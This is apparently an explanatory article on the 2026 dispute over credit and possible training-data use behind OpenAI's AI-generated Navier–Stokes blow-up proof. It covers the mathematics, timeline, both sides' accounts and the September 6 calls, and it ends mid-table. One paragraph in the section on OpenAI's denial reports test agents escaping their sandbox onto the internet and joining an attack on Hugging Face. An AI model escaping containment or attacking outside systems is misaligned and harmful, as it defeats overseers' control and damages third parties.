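# The dispute between Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes proof

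## The equations, the people and the order of events

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for the motion of fluids, can break down. It showed that a fluid that starts at rest, under a perfectly smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars from the Clay Mathematics Institute. About thirteen hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic had published similar results for several related equations, along with a statement by Buckmaster. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's AI coding tool. Buckmaster wrote that he had asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and had got no answer, and he described pressure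 over credit in two calls on September 6. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was accusing nobody. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI denied that its researchers or AI agents had seen the pair's work. It said it could not rule out that data from their use of its products, with names and account details removed, had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the big AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

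### The equations

Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description of the prize problem, writes the equations component by component. In the shorter vector form they read:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u(x, t) is the fluid's velocity at point x and time t, and p(x, t) is its pressure. Both are unknown, while the starting velocity and the force f are given.

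The first line is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with the acceleration on the left and the forces on the right. The acceleration has two parts. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The term (u · ∇)u accounts for the parcel moving to points where the velocity is different. For example, water speeds up as it enters a narrow stretch of pipe, even if the flow at each point of the pipe never changes. This second term makes the equation nonlinear because the velocity multiplies its own derivatives, and OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* attributes most of the difficulty of the analysis to it.

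On the right, νΔu is friction within the fluid. Here ν is the viscosity, high for honey and low for water, and Δ (the Laplacian) measures how far the velocity at a point differs from the average around it. The term therefore pulls each parcel's velocity towards that of its neighbours and evens out sharp differences. The term −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low. The last term, f, is an external force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second line of the system is the condition that the fluid is incompressible, so as much of it flows into any small region as flows out.

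When the viscosity ν is zero, there is no friction and the Navier–Stokes equations become the Euler equations. These are not on the Clay Institute's list, although Fefferman calls the same questions about them very important. Without viscosity, nothing in the equations smooths the motion, and specialists long thought a breakdown more plausible for Euler than for Navier–Stokes. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Córdoba, one of the mathematicians behind the method at issue here, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

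A function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order. From a smooth start, a solution exists and stays smooth for at least a short time, and the longest time for which it does so is the blow-up time. If that time is finite, the solution has a singularity, or blow-up. For Navier–Stokes, the velocity must then become unbounded as the blow-up time approaches. For Euler, the known criterion is that the maximum vorticity (the local spin of the fluid), integrated from the start to the blow-up time, is infinite.

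A fluid's speed can grow without limit while its energy stays finite, because the region of fast flow can shrink. In OpenAI's solution, if τ is the time left before the singularity, the top speeds grow roughly as 1/√τ while the volume of the fast core shrinks roughly as τ^(3/2). Kinetic energy is proportional to speed squared times volume, so the energy of the core falls roughly as √τ and tends to zero. Real fluids do not reach infinite speed, because they consist of molecules, while the equations treat them as continuous at every scale. For this reason, Quanta Magazine sees no immediate practical consequences in the result.

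### Forced and unforced

The Clay Institute asks for a proof of any one of four statements, which Fefferman labels A to D.

- A: In unbounded three-dimensional space, with no external force, every smooth starting velocity that dies away fast enough at large distances leads to a solution that stays smooth, with bounded energy, for all time.
- B: The same holds for a fluid whose motion repeats periodically in space, like a pattern of identical boxes.
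- C: In unbounded space there is some smooth starting velocity and some smooth force, both dying away at large distances, for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.
- D: The same breakdown occurs in the periodic setting.

C therefore covers more than the denial of A, because the force is zero in A and B, while the solver may choose it in C and D. An unforced blow-up from one of the starting velocities that A allows would disprove A and also prove C, with f equal to zero, but a forced blow-up would leave A unresolved. Most experts had left f out of the problem because they assumed it made no difference to whether the equations blow up, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*.

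Most of the difficulty in C and D comes from requiring the force to be smooth. Without that condition the problem is trivial. You could take any incompressible flow, even one that becomes infinitely fast at noon, work out all the other terms in the first equation, and define f as whatever is left over. The equation would then hold by construction. But f would normally become infinite at noon too, so the singularity would have been built into the force. OpenAI's paper describes the challenge as making the terms cancel so well that, even if they diverge individually, f and all its derivatives remain finite through the singular time.

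Alpöge and Buckmaster published three results, all with a smooth force. One is for the Euler equations in three dimensions. According to a later paper, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), the force in that result stays smooth in space and time through the moment the singularity forms. Another is for the Boussinesq equations, in which temperature differences drive the fluid by buoyancy. The flow in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing* starts with cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid. The third is for the incompressible porous medium equation, which describes fluid seeping through something like sand. They also said they had a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, which Lean had not finished checking and which they did not release.

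OpenAI published two results. Its Navier–Stokes theorem establishes both C and D, with a smooth force that acts only in a bounded region and for a bounded time. Its Euler theorem has no force. The two groups therefore proved different things about the Euler equations, and only OpenAI had a result for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves.

On November 20, Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted a human-readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu of unforced Euler blow-up, written with heavy AI assistance and formalized in Lean. The post also announced an unforced Navier–Stokes singularity of the kind that A and B exclude.

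### Lean and Codex

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which a person or an AI model writes out a theorem and its proof in enough detail for software to check every step. If the check succeeds, the theorem as written follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, as Quanta Magazine notes of all such proofs. The formal statements in *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's public collection of its Lean files, correspond to C and D of the Millennium problem, for every positive viscosity. Alpöge and Buckmaster also published Lean proofs. The parties therefore don't dispute the correctness of the mathematics. They disagree about who had an argument first and what the person or model that wrote a Lean file had read beforehand, and the files don't record either.

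Codex is built for programming. A user points it at some files and gives instructions in ordinary language, and an OpenAI model reads the files and writes or edits them. It also suits mathematicians, because draft papers and Lean proofs are text files. What the model reads during a session reaches OpenAI, and sometimes that includes material the user shared by accident. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) worries that a secret access key that slips into one user's Codex session might resurface in another's. Buckmaster and Alpöge ran Codex mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used Anthropic's Claude. An unreleased internal OpenAI model proved the Navier–Stokes theorem. OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its publicly available model. OpenAI's team used Codex too, to combine the findings of its separate groups of agents.

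### The people

According to Quanta Magazine, both of the AI-assisted groups relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa began constructing singularities by pure analysis, while most of the field was turning to computer-assisted proofs. He and Córdoba then built blow-up solutions by stacking infinitely many layers of flow, using a force. By 2023 they had a singularity for the Euler equations, but with a rough force. In the version that OpenAI's Euler paper cites, the force has slightly less than one and a half derivatives, whereas the prize problem requires infinitely many. Fefferman told Quanta that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

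Tristan Buckmaster is a professor at NYU's Courant Institute who studies how singularities form in fluids. He shared the 2019 Clay Research Award for work with Vlad Vicol showing that a weaker, generalized kind of solution to the Navier–Stokes equations need not be unique. About a year before the dispute, he and Alpöge began working on the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa programme. Buckmaster says that this was a private collaboration that involved neither man's employer, and that he paid for his group's AI tools from his own research funds.

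The central figure on OpenAI's side is Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team. He was on both September 6 calls, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes him answering reporters at the company's press briefing. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create its "o-series" of reasoning models, also took part in the Navier–Stokes effort. He called it a "week long collaboration with myself and others" in a public post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026). Mark Chen is OpenAI's chief research officer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly defended Bubeck, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

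### The order of events

Most of the dates below come from only one party's account. Buckmaster is the source for August 15, August 22 and September 3. OpenAI is the source for August 28, September 1 and September 5, and for the timing of its Lean check. Both sides describe the talks of September 6, but their accounts differ. Only the publications have public time stamps.

Sources date the pair's release to either September 7 or September 8, depending on the time zone. According to Scientific American, it came at 11:58 p.m. on Monday, September 7, in New York, which was 3:58 a.m. UTC on September 8. By 4:27 a.m. UTC, Tao (2026) had called the result "a remarkable achievement" on Mastodon. Tao's longer blog post, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026), followed within the hour and is dated September 7 because it was still Monday evening in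 California. OpenAI (2026) announced its proof in a thread on X at 5:20 p.m. UTC on September 8 (1:20 p.m. in New York). Buckmaster was already quoting from the company's web page about twenty minutes before the announcement.

- August 15: Alpöge and Buckmaster obtain blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler and Boussinesq equations.
- August 22: They verify the proof in Lean, and start turning it into something people can read.
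- August 28: OpenAI begins training its new internal model.
- September 1: OpenAI hears a rumour that somebody has resolved two Millennium Prize Problems, and sets the model to work on all the open ones.
- September 3: Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours and gets a reply the same day.
- September 5: OpenAI's agents arrive at the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started.
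- September 6: OpenAI completes the Lean version, which took another 17 hours. In the afternoon Buckmaster speaks twice with Bubeck and a second OpenAI employee. Alpöge is not on the calls.
- September 7, just before midnight in New York: Alpöge and Buckmaster publish their papers and Lean files, with Buckmaster's statement.
- September 8: OpenAI publishes its proof, its Lean files and its account of how it found them. Bubeck, who had at first posted only a short message calling the allegations "false and inflammatory", gives his own version of the talks on X, and Altman backs him less than half an hour later.

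## The case made by Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster set out most of the pair's case in the four-page statement he published with the papers. He wrote it alone, in the first person. The papers' notes on AI use add detail about how the two men worked. Both men responded to OpenAI's account on September 8, and in November they added a claim about a proof they had not released.

### The collaboration

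Buckmaster calls the work "a purely personal collaboration" with no institutional agreement, unlike his earlier project with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The research funds that paid for his group's AI tools also covered what he calls a large bill from OpenAI. He was therefore a paying customer of OpenAI, which matters to his complaint.

Progress was slow for most of the year. Buckmaster and Alpöge read the literature and improved preliminary results until they had blow-up with a smooth force for the porous medium equation. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) describes how the work on that result was divided. The three used Claude to identify the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier proof and reproduce the argument. The ideas for adapting the proof were their own, but they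 had Claude and Codex write most of the text and do the delicate bookkeeping of constants and derivatives. Claude's first version was too complicated, so they simplified it, partly with ideas from convex integration, a technique Buckmaster had worked on before that builds solutions out of finer and finer oscillations.

The breakthrough of August 15 was also made with Claude. According to *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, the pair gave the model ideas from their porous-medium work and tried a series of forms for the solution with it until one blew up. They then spent weeks on the write-up with Claude and Codex, at first with GPT-5.6 Sol. Buckmaster says they used the newer Astra only for write-ups and auditing their arguments. The paper also says that throughout the collaboration they had "generally" put all their intermediate write-ups into Codex, for simplification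 and ideas. If so, OpenAI's servers received worked-out arguments as well as passing questions.

The word "personal" needs some qualification. According to TNW, Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof. In their November paper, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) write that Anthropic models produced their first proof without a force. They also thank Anthropic "for supporting the collaboration from which this paper grew". This doesn't contradict Buckmaster's statement outright, since an employee can use company models without an agreement between the company and a university, but it does suggest that Anthropic was closer to the work than the statement implies. Alpöge said he and Claude had been trying things out "in the corner rather than anything institutional".

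### Why they published poor write-ups

Buckmaster apologised for the papers on the day they came out. He said the Boussinesq and Euler write-ups read more like supervised model output than a mathematician's own work, and he called the Euler one "AI slop". He and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable from the first page. In their porous-medium paper, they still describe the other two papers as forthcoming and ask the community for patience.

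The statement attributes the change of plan to "outside factors". On September 6 OpenAI told Buckmaster that it had a proof for forced Navier–Stokes, and one of its proposals was that the pair post their Euler result and OpenAI post its own the next day. If the pair had kept to their schedule and OpenAI had gone ahead, readers would have seen the stronger theorem first, and the Euler and Boussinesq results would have looked like follow-ups. Buckmaster doesn't spell this out, but he says he went public because the alternative was to let "a sequence of announcements say something I know to be false". Tao wrote that the two had been reworking the arguments for weeks and had to release them far earlier than planned. He refers readers to Buckmaster's statement for the reason, so his post isn't independent evidence of the pressure.

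Buckmaster had originally wanted an unhurried discussion of how mathematicians should now train students, assign credit and referee papers. He thought the results mattered less than the fact that a mathematician and a language model could now do such work in a month, and he compared the moment to Deep Blue's chess match against Kasparov.

### The email of September 3

Buckmaster's statement includes the full text of his email to "a prominent mathematician at OpenAI", whom he doesn't name. When he sent it, a rumour was circulating that Anthropic had resolved a major open problem. Some versions mentioned Alpöge. Buckmaster had heard the rumour the day before from a colleague at NYU, who had heard it from an analyst in the UK. Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI.

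In the email, Buckmaster wrote that the rumour was probably about him, that people were confused about which problem it concerned, and that the work was not an institutional effort. He said the pair were confident in their results and would soon post the paper and the formalization together. He explained that he was writing privately so that the recipient would have the facts to deal with the matter at OpenAI.

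The reply came the same day, saying that any details would be useful "to avoid competing here" and offering computing power. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week. On Friday, September 4, OpenAI asked to meet that day, and he again suggested the following week. At 12:45 on Sunday, OpenAI asked whether he could meet "at any point today", and the two calls took place that afternoon.

The email names no equation or method, so it can't have revealed the approach to the proof. It also came two days after OpenAI says it began work. If the text is accurate, the email does show that OpenAI knew before the calls that Buckmaster had unpublished results on the way and regarded them as his and Alpöge's own. The reply's phrase about competing is consistent with OpenAI's later account that its agents were already working on the Millennium problems.

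### The inference

Buckmaster doesn't set out his suspicion as a formal argument, but his statement contains its steps:

1. Almost nobody else was trying to reach the prize problem through a smooth force.
2. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex for the whole of the project.
3. Word of their progress reached OpenAI.
4. OpenAI sent its first prompt after that, and within days it had a proof with a smooth force.
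5. When Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their sessions, he got no answer.

The first step matters most. When Alpöge asked by text for the precise theorem, he was told it was forced blow-up, with a smooth force, under options C and D of the official problem. Buckmaster writes that the word "forced" was "a bright red flag". He thinks nobody arrives at that direction "in a few days by giving a model the problem statement".

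*Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) gives some support to his claim that the field was small. It distinguishes two main ways of building singularities in fluids. The first is to look for solutions that keep the same shape as they shrink, and the notes list fourteen researchers who have worked on this, followed by an ellipsis. The second is the layered method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, for which the notes list OpenAI and seven researchers, including Buckmaster and Alpöge.

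The route was public, though few people were working on it. Options C and D are in the official description of the problem, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their constructions. With Fan Zheng, they had also applied the method to the hypodissipative Navier–Stokes equations, a version with weaker friction. Buckmaster insists that the programme was Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. A model that could draw on the published literature could have found the route without access to anybody's drafts.

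His doubts grew during the calls because OpenAI's description of its work changed. He says OpenAI first told him that it had simply given the model the problem statement. He later learned that a team had been involved and had started the model on easier problems, including Euler. The team's involvement matters to his argument because people who choose a direction for a model can be influenced by what they have heard.

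The fifth step depends on the distinction between looking up data and training on it. An AI agent might retrieve a user's stored sessions while it works on a problem. Or a company might train a model on those sessions, and the model could then be better at that kind of argument without looking anything up. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model "did not look up user data". That reply addressed only the first possibility, so he asked again about training.

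The five steps can support two separate conclusions. The first is that news of the pair's work prompted or steered OpenAI's effort, which could be true even if Codex played no part. The second is that their drafts helped to train the model, which depends on the second and fifth steps. But if OpenAI's researchers had heard enough to point the model towards a smooth force, the shared route would no longer be a reason to suspect that the model was trained on their drafts.

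### What Buckmaster disclaims

Near the end of the statement, Buckmaster says that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know what the model had done, or how. He wrote "I do not know whether our data was used" and "I am not accusing anyone of anything," which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* also quotes. He said he was reporting only what OpenAI had told him and proposed to him, and when. If an OpenAI model had closed the gap to Navier–Stokes, he said, that was remarkable and the company should announce it loudly, "with the history intact".

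Many readers drew the conclusion anyway. One X user reduced the statement to a short list that ended with the unanswered question about training and left out the disclaimers. According to eChai Ventures, by late morning the post had 263,000 views and more engagement than any other account of the dispute that day. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepted that rumours had influenced OpenAI's choice of path but called the insinuation about training unfair. Buckmaster's disclaimers are explicit, but the suspicion is hard to miss because he chose to put the Codex sessions, the "red flag" and the unanswered question in the same short document.

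### The posts of September 8

About six hours after the statement, Buckmaster posted that the power of the new models was a far bigger story than the dispute, and that he hoped the laboratories would "set the petty posturing aside". Later that day, after reading OpenAI's account, he wrote a more pointed post, which eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces. He quoted OpenAI's sentence about having trained a new internal model since August 28 and wrote that the company was "openly admitting they used training data from a period after we found our result". He asked, "Is it ethical to use customer's data to try to scoop their customer?"

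The order of the dates supports him. By his account, the pair had both their result and the Lean check before August 28, so drafts of the proof could have existed when training began. But the sentence he quoted gives only the training dates, not the sources of the data or its dates, and OpenAI could have collected the data months earlier. His question also assumes that OpenAI used a customer's data, though he had said that morning that he did not know whether it had.

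Alpöge was friendlier. He quoted OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out a contribution from de-identified data (user data stripped of names and account details) and wrote "props to them for straight coming clean". OpenAI had called such a contribution unlikely, so "coming clean" overstates what the company admitted. Alpöge wrote that he liked many people at OpenAI, would have been glad to collaborate and did not care about authorship of the Navier–Stokes step. Overhearing part of the talks about leaving him off the paper had settled the matter for him. He called the outcome a shame.

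He also said that OpenAI's proof, as far as he had read, looked less like the pair's published work than like another Euler proof they had. They jokingly called that proof "smooth criminale", after Craik–Criminale waves, which are carried by a background flow that stretches and amplifies them. In November, Alpöge and colleagues made the claim formally, writing that Alpöge and Buckmaster had completed a second proof with a smooth force before OpenAI released its Euler paper. They wrote that this proof used the same wave mechanism as OpenAI's, including the same reduced equations for a wave's amplitude. They added that their unpublished hypodissipative work already contained much of the argument for removing the force.

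This strengthens the pair's case, because a comparison with only their published papers would understate how much OpenAI's work had in common with their drafts. It also fits Buckmaster's remark, in a statement written before OpenAI published, that the hypodissipative work suggested a path to unforced Euler. However, the pair have not released the second proof, and Alpöge first mentioned it publicly after OpenAI's papers were online. The November paper also does not say whether that proof was among the drafts they put into Codex.

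### What each step rests on

OpenAI's account documents much of the chronology, including the rumours that prompted the company to start. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI also says it later realised the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI's published theorem confirms that the force is smooth. The company doesn't dispute that the pair used its products, since it refers to data "derived from their usage".

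Buckmaster and Alpöge are the only source for the rest of the facts, including the dates of their proofs in August, how much of their drafting went through Codex, the tips Alpöge received, and the wording of the emails. The claim that a question about training went unanswered rests on Buckmaster's report of a private conversation. OpenAI has since answered the question in public, first with the line Alpöge quoted and then with a flat denial covering the last two months of Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

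The claim that the model's choice of route came from the pair's work, by rumour or through training, is an inference from the small number of people in the field and the order of the dates. Neither man has published direct evidence that their drafts were in the training data, and Buckmaster's statement doesn't claim that they were.

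## OpenAI's account and its denial

In response to the suspicion, OpenAI says that it gave a very strong general model every version of the problem, and that the model found the forced solution without anyone at the company having seen the pair's drafts. Most of the detail comes from the post that OpenAI published with the proof on September 8. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on the search for an unforced blow-up, notes that the mathematical papers "describe no method". Bubeck, Chen, Altman and Brown made further points to reporters and on X.

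### The agent run

OpenAI set a large number of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other prominent problems. The agents were copies of the internal model that worked in a loop and could run code and read previously saved web pages. OpenAI divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents within a group could message one another.

OpenAI says it gave different groups different versions of each problem, and that for Navier–Stokes it suggested all four official options. Some groups got statements A and B, which say that unforced solutions stay smooth, and others got C and D, which allow a force and assert a breakdown. This explains the word "forced", which Buckmaster had called a red flag, but not how the agents found a working construction, which is the hard part.

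OpenAI also gave the agents some problems it considered easier, including whether solutions of the Euler equations always stay smooth. Nearly 100 agents worked on that question for about 50 hours and found a blow-up with no force, which OpenAI says surprised its staff. The pair's August proof used a force, so the absence of one in the Euler result is some evidence that the model was not reproducing their proof. But Alpöge and his co-authors have written that their unpublished work already contained much of the argument for removing the force, which weakens that evidence.

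Because of the Euler result, OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. The company moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and included the Euler solution in their prompts. When a further trained version of the internal model became available, it switched the agents to that version. Staff encouraged the groups of agents to try different approaches. They later used Codex, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and shared them with the other groups in follow-up prompts. OpenAI says these prompts drew only on the agents' own intermediate results, and that the group that found the proof had received such guidance.

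The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, that left roughly 38 hours for the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. Across all the problems, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and produced about 300 billion tokens. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) estimate the Navier–Stokes output at about 100 billion words.

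Executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, with about $6.5 million of that for the Navier–Stokes part. OpenAI presumably paid less than a customer would. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was near $1 million.

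The size of the search somewhat supports OpenAI's account, since a model that had memorised a finished proof shouldn't need 130 billion tokens to write it down. But nobody suggests that the pair's drafts contained a finished proof for Navier–Stokes. A model that had learned a useful idea from them would still have had a lot of work to do, so a long search is compatible with either account.

It is less clear how much the humans contributed. In the first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says that this turned out to be untrue, and OpenAI's post does describe people choosing the problems, moving agents between them and passing ideas from group to group. TNW reports that Bubeck later replied that the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. Bubeck's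 statements and OpenAI's post can both be accurate if "human input" means mathematical ideas, but people can decide which direction gets more agents without knowing any fluid dynamics.

### The denial, clause by clause

OpenAI posted its denial on X three minutes after announcing the proof, according to eChai. The same passage appears in the company's longer post. Some parts of the denial are much stronger than others.

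OpenAI says its researchers and agents "did not see any of their work through any means" until Buckmaster and Alpöge released it. According to Scientific American, Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts.

These statements come from people with an interest in the matter, but OpenAI's behaviour gives them some support. The company says that when it contacted the pair on September 6, it believed from the rumour that they too had solved Navier–Stokes, and that it learned only then that they had solved forced Euler. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge fits this account, because it promised "all the academic accolades" for the result to Alpöge and Buckmaster. That would be an odd offer if he had read their drafts and knew that they had not got that far. Bubeck sent the message before the quarrel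 began, so it is better evidence than anything either side wrote afterwards. But it is evidence only of what Bubeck believed, not of what the model had learned in training.

The next clause, "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem", is narrower. Chen told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data for this purpose, and said he was disappointed by the allegations, according to TNW's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. In support, Brown said the model ran on clusters (groups of linked computers) with heightened security and no live access to the web. The agents could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers in the cached copy of the internet, but not Alpöge and Buckmaster's, because the pair published theirs more than a day after the agents finished.

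OpenAI also says that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, as it does in all evaluations of its most advanced models. This assurance depends on safeguards that had failed two months earlier, and TNW points out that nobody outside the company can check it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped from their isolated environments onto the internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Brown wrote that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. None of this is evidence that the Navier–Stokes agents got out or reached anyone's files.

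After the clause about looking up a user's data, OpenAI adds a qualification about training on it. It says it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products helped improve its models, though it calls this "unlikely". Chen wrote on X that OpenAI uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex "in a holistic way", and that every company with a large language model does the same.

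The qualification reads more naturally as a statement about the limits of what the company could trace than as the confession many readers took it for. Removing names from data makes it harder to find one customer's text in it. OpenAI doesn't say why it considers a contribution unlikely. It also doesn't say whether the pair had opted out of training, which would largely settle the question.

OpenAI ends the passage by arguing that the proofs "differ significantly" and that in the Euler case even the theorems are different, since one has a force and the other doesn't. Altman wrote on X that "the approaches appear to be different" now that OpenAI could see the pair's work. Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved Euler by totally different means. But Scientific American, reporting on the same briefing, says that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to the pair's. eChai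 reads that as a concession by Bubeck, although the magazine's article doesn't make clear whether the statement was his or the magazine's. OpenAI's strongest claim of difference is therefore about Euler, although the dispute is mainly about Navier–Stokes.

### Motive and conduct

OpenAI doesn't deny that rumours prompted the work. Altman wrote that online rumours had credited Anthropic's models with solving one of the Millennium problems, and that OpenAI was "curious if ours could do it too". In his account, OpenAI was testing itself against a rival company and had no particular mathematicians in mind. Bubeck says that Alpöge's posts on X led OpenAI to believe the project was at least partly Anthropic's. He also says that Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee unprompted that Wednesday, apparently September 2. TNW doesn't report what Alpöge told the employee.

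This is believable for September 1, when OpenAI says it had only the rumour. It is harder to believe for the whole week, because on September 3 Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at the company to say the work was not an institutional effort. The agents reached their proof two days later. OpenAI's post says it "later realised" whom the rumour concerned but gives no date.

Altman defended the team's conduct as well as its motive, writing that he had talked to the team for much of that weekend and that all of them, including Bubeck, had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". He said OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first, to suggest that they should receive the prize, and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes paper. The company's post adds that it offered to show them all of its prompts and, later, the proof. The offer to share the prompts counts in OpenAI's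 favour, because the pair were the people most likely to find something wrong with them, though prompts would reveal nothing about training data. Altman's account of the offers seems to rest on what his staff told him, and Buckmaster describes the same talks very differently. Bubeck has apologised for one remark in them.

### From "cannot rule out" to "impossible"

On the evening of September 9, a day after the post, OpenAI gave the New York Times a much stronger statement, which Smithsonian Magazine quotes. The company said "categorically" that it was "impossible" for any prompt Buckmaster had given Codex in the previous two months to have affected the system, through training or otherwise. This answered the question Buckmaster says he had asked twice on September 6.

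OpenAI's Tuesday statement covered both men, all of its products and any period, while its Wednesday statement covered only Buckmaster, one product and the two months since about July 9. Those months include the August 15 breakthrough and the write-ups that followed, which are the drafts most likely to have helped with forced blow-up, but they leave out most of the year-long collaboration. Both statements would be true if, for example, user data takes more than two months to reach a model in training. OpenAI may have had some other reason, such as a setting on Buckmaster's account, but the quoted statement doesn't give one.

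OpenAI's position seems to have hardened further during September. By September 13 the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, was calling the "cannot rule out" sentence part of the company's "initial account". Later in the month, Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote that OpenAI "says its investigation ruled out any influence" from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. The September 8 post mentions no investigation, so the company had apparently said more since, perhaps in a revised version of the post. Gusev and Bernal Neira also don't mention the two-month limit, which they may have omitted for brevity or OpenAI may have dropped.

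An investigation that ruled out any influence would be the best evidence in OpenAI's favour if outsiders could see it. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe neither the investigation's method nor its records, and write that they "cannot settle who did what". Just after the announcement, TNW had asked which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on data from them. It had also asked for the agents' logs, which would show what the agents read and where the decisive ideas first appeared. OpenAI would have to open a separate set of records to show what was in the model's training data.

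The model's later results also help OpenAI's case. In late September the company announced that the model had since solved over 100 other open problems across most of mathematics. It also announced an independent advisory group of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to help coordinate the release of the solutions. A month later it adopted a new procedure for publishing. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that OpenAI had already handed three more results to experts it calls "shepherds", who would complete the work. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how much time some computing problems require.

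Buckmaster is suspicious partly because it seemed unlikely that a model could get so far in a few days. The model's results on a hundred other problems make that much less surprising, but they don't show what it had learned from by September 5.

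## What was said in the September 6 calls

Buckmaster and Bubeck both say that, in their conversation that Sunday, Bubeck called Alpöge's job at Anthropic an obstacle and made a remark about Buckmaster's career. They disagree about what Bubeck meant by either comment and about who turned the talks hostile.

The two calls were between Buckmaster, Bubeck and a second OpenAI employee, whom neither Buckmaster nor Scientific American names. Buckmaster writes that Bubeck "joined", so the second employee was probably the mathematician Buckmaster had emailed on September 3. Other members of OpenAI's team messaged Bubeck on an internal chat while he talked. Alpöge was on neither call, but he and Bubeck exchanged texts.

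Buckmaster wrote first on September 3, and OpenAI did not begin asking for an immediate meeting until the Friday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, incorrectly writes that OpenAI had "desperately asked" for a call since September 3.

Few public documents relate to the talks. Bubeck has confirmed that a screenshot of his first text to Alpöge is genuine, and OpenAI described its approach to the pair in its September 8 post. In the table, Bubeck's account comes from TNW's report of his posts on X.

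| Point | Buckmaster | Bubeck | Public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | OpenAI first said it had simply given the model the problem statement, then described the work of a whole team | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics | Bubeck's first text: "very little human input". OpenAI's post: staff chose problems and guided the agents |
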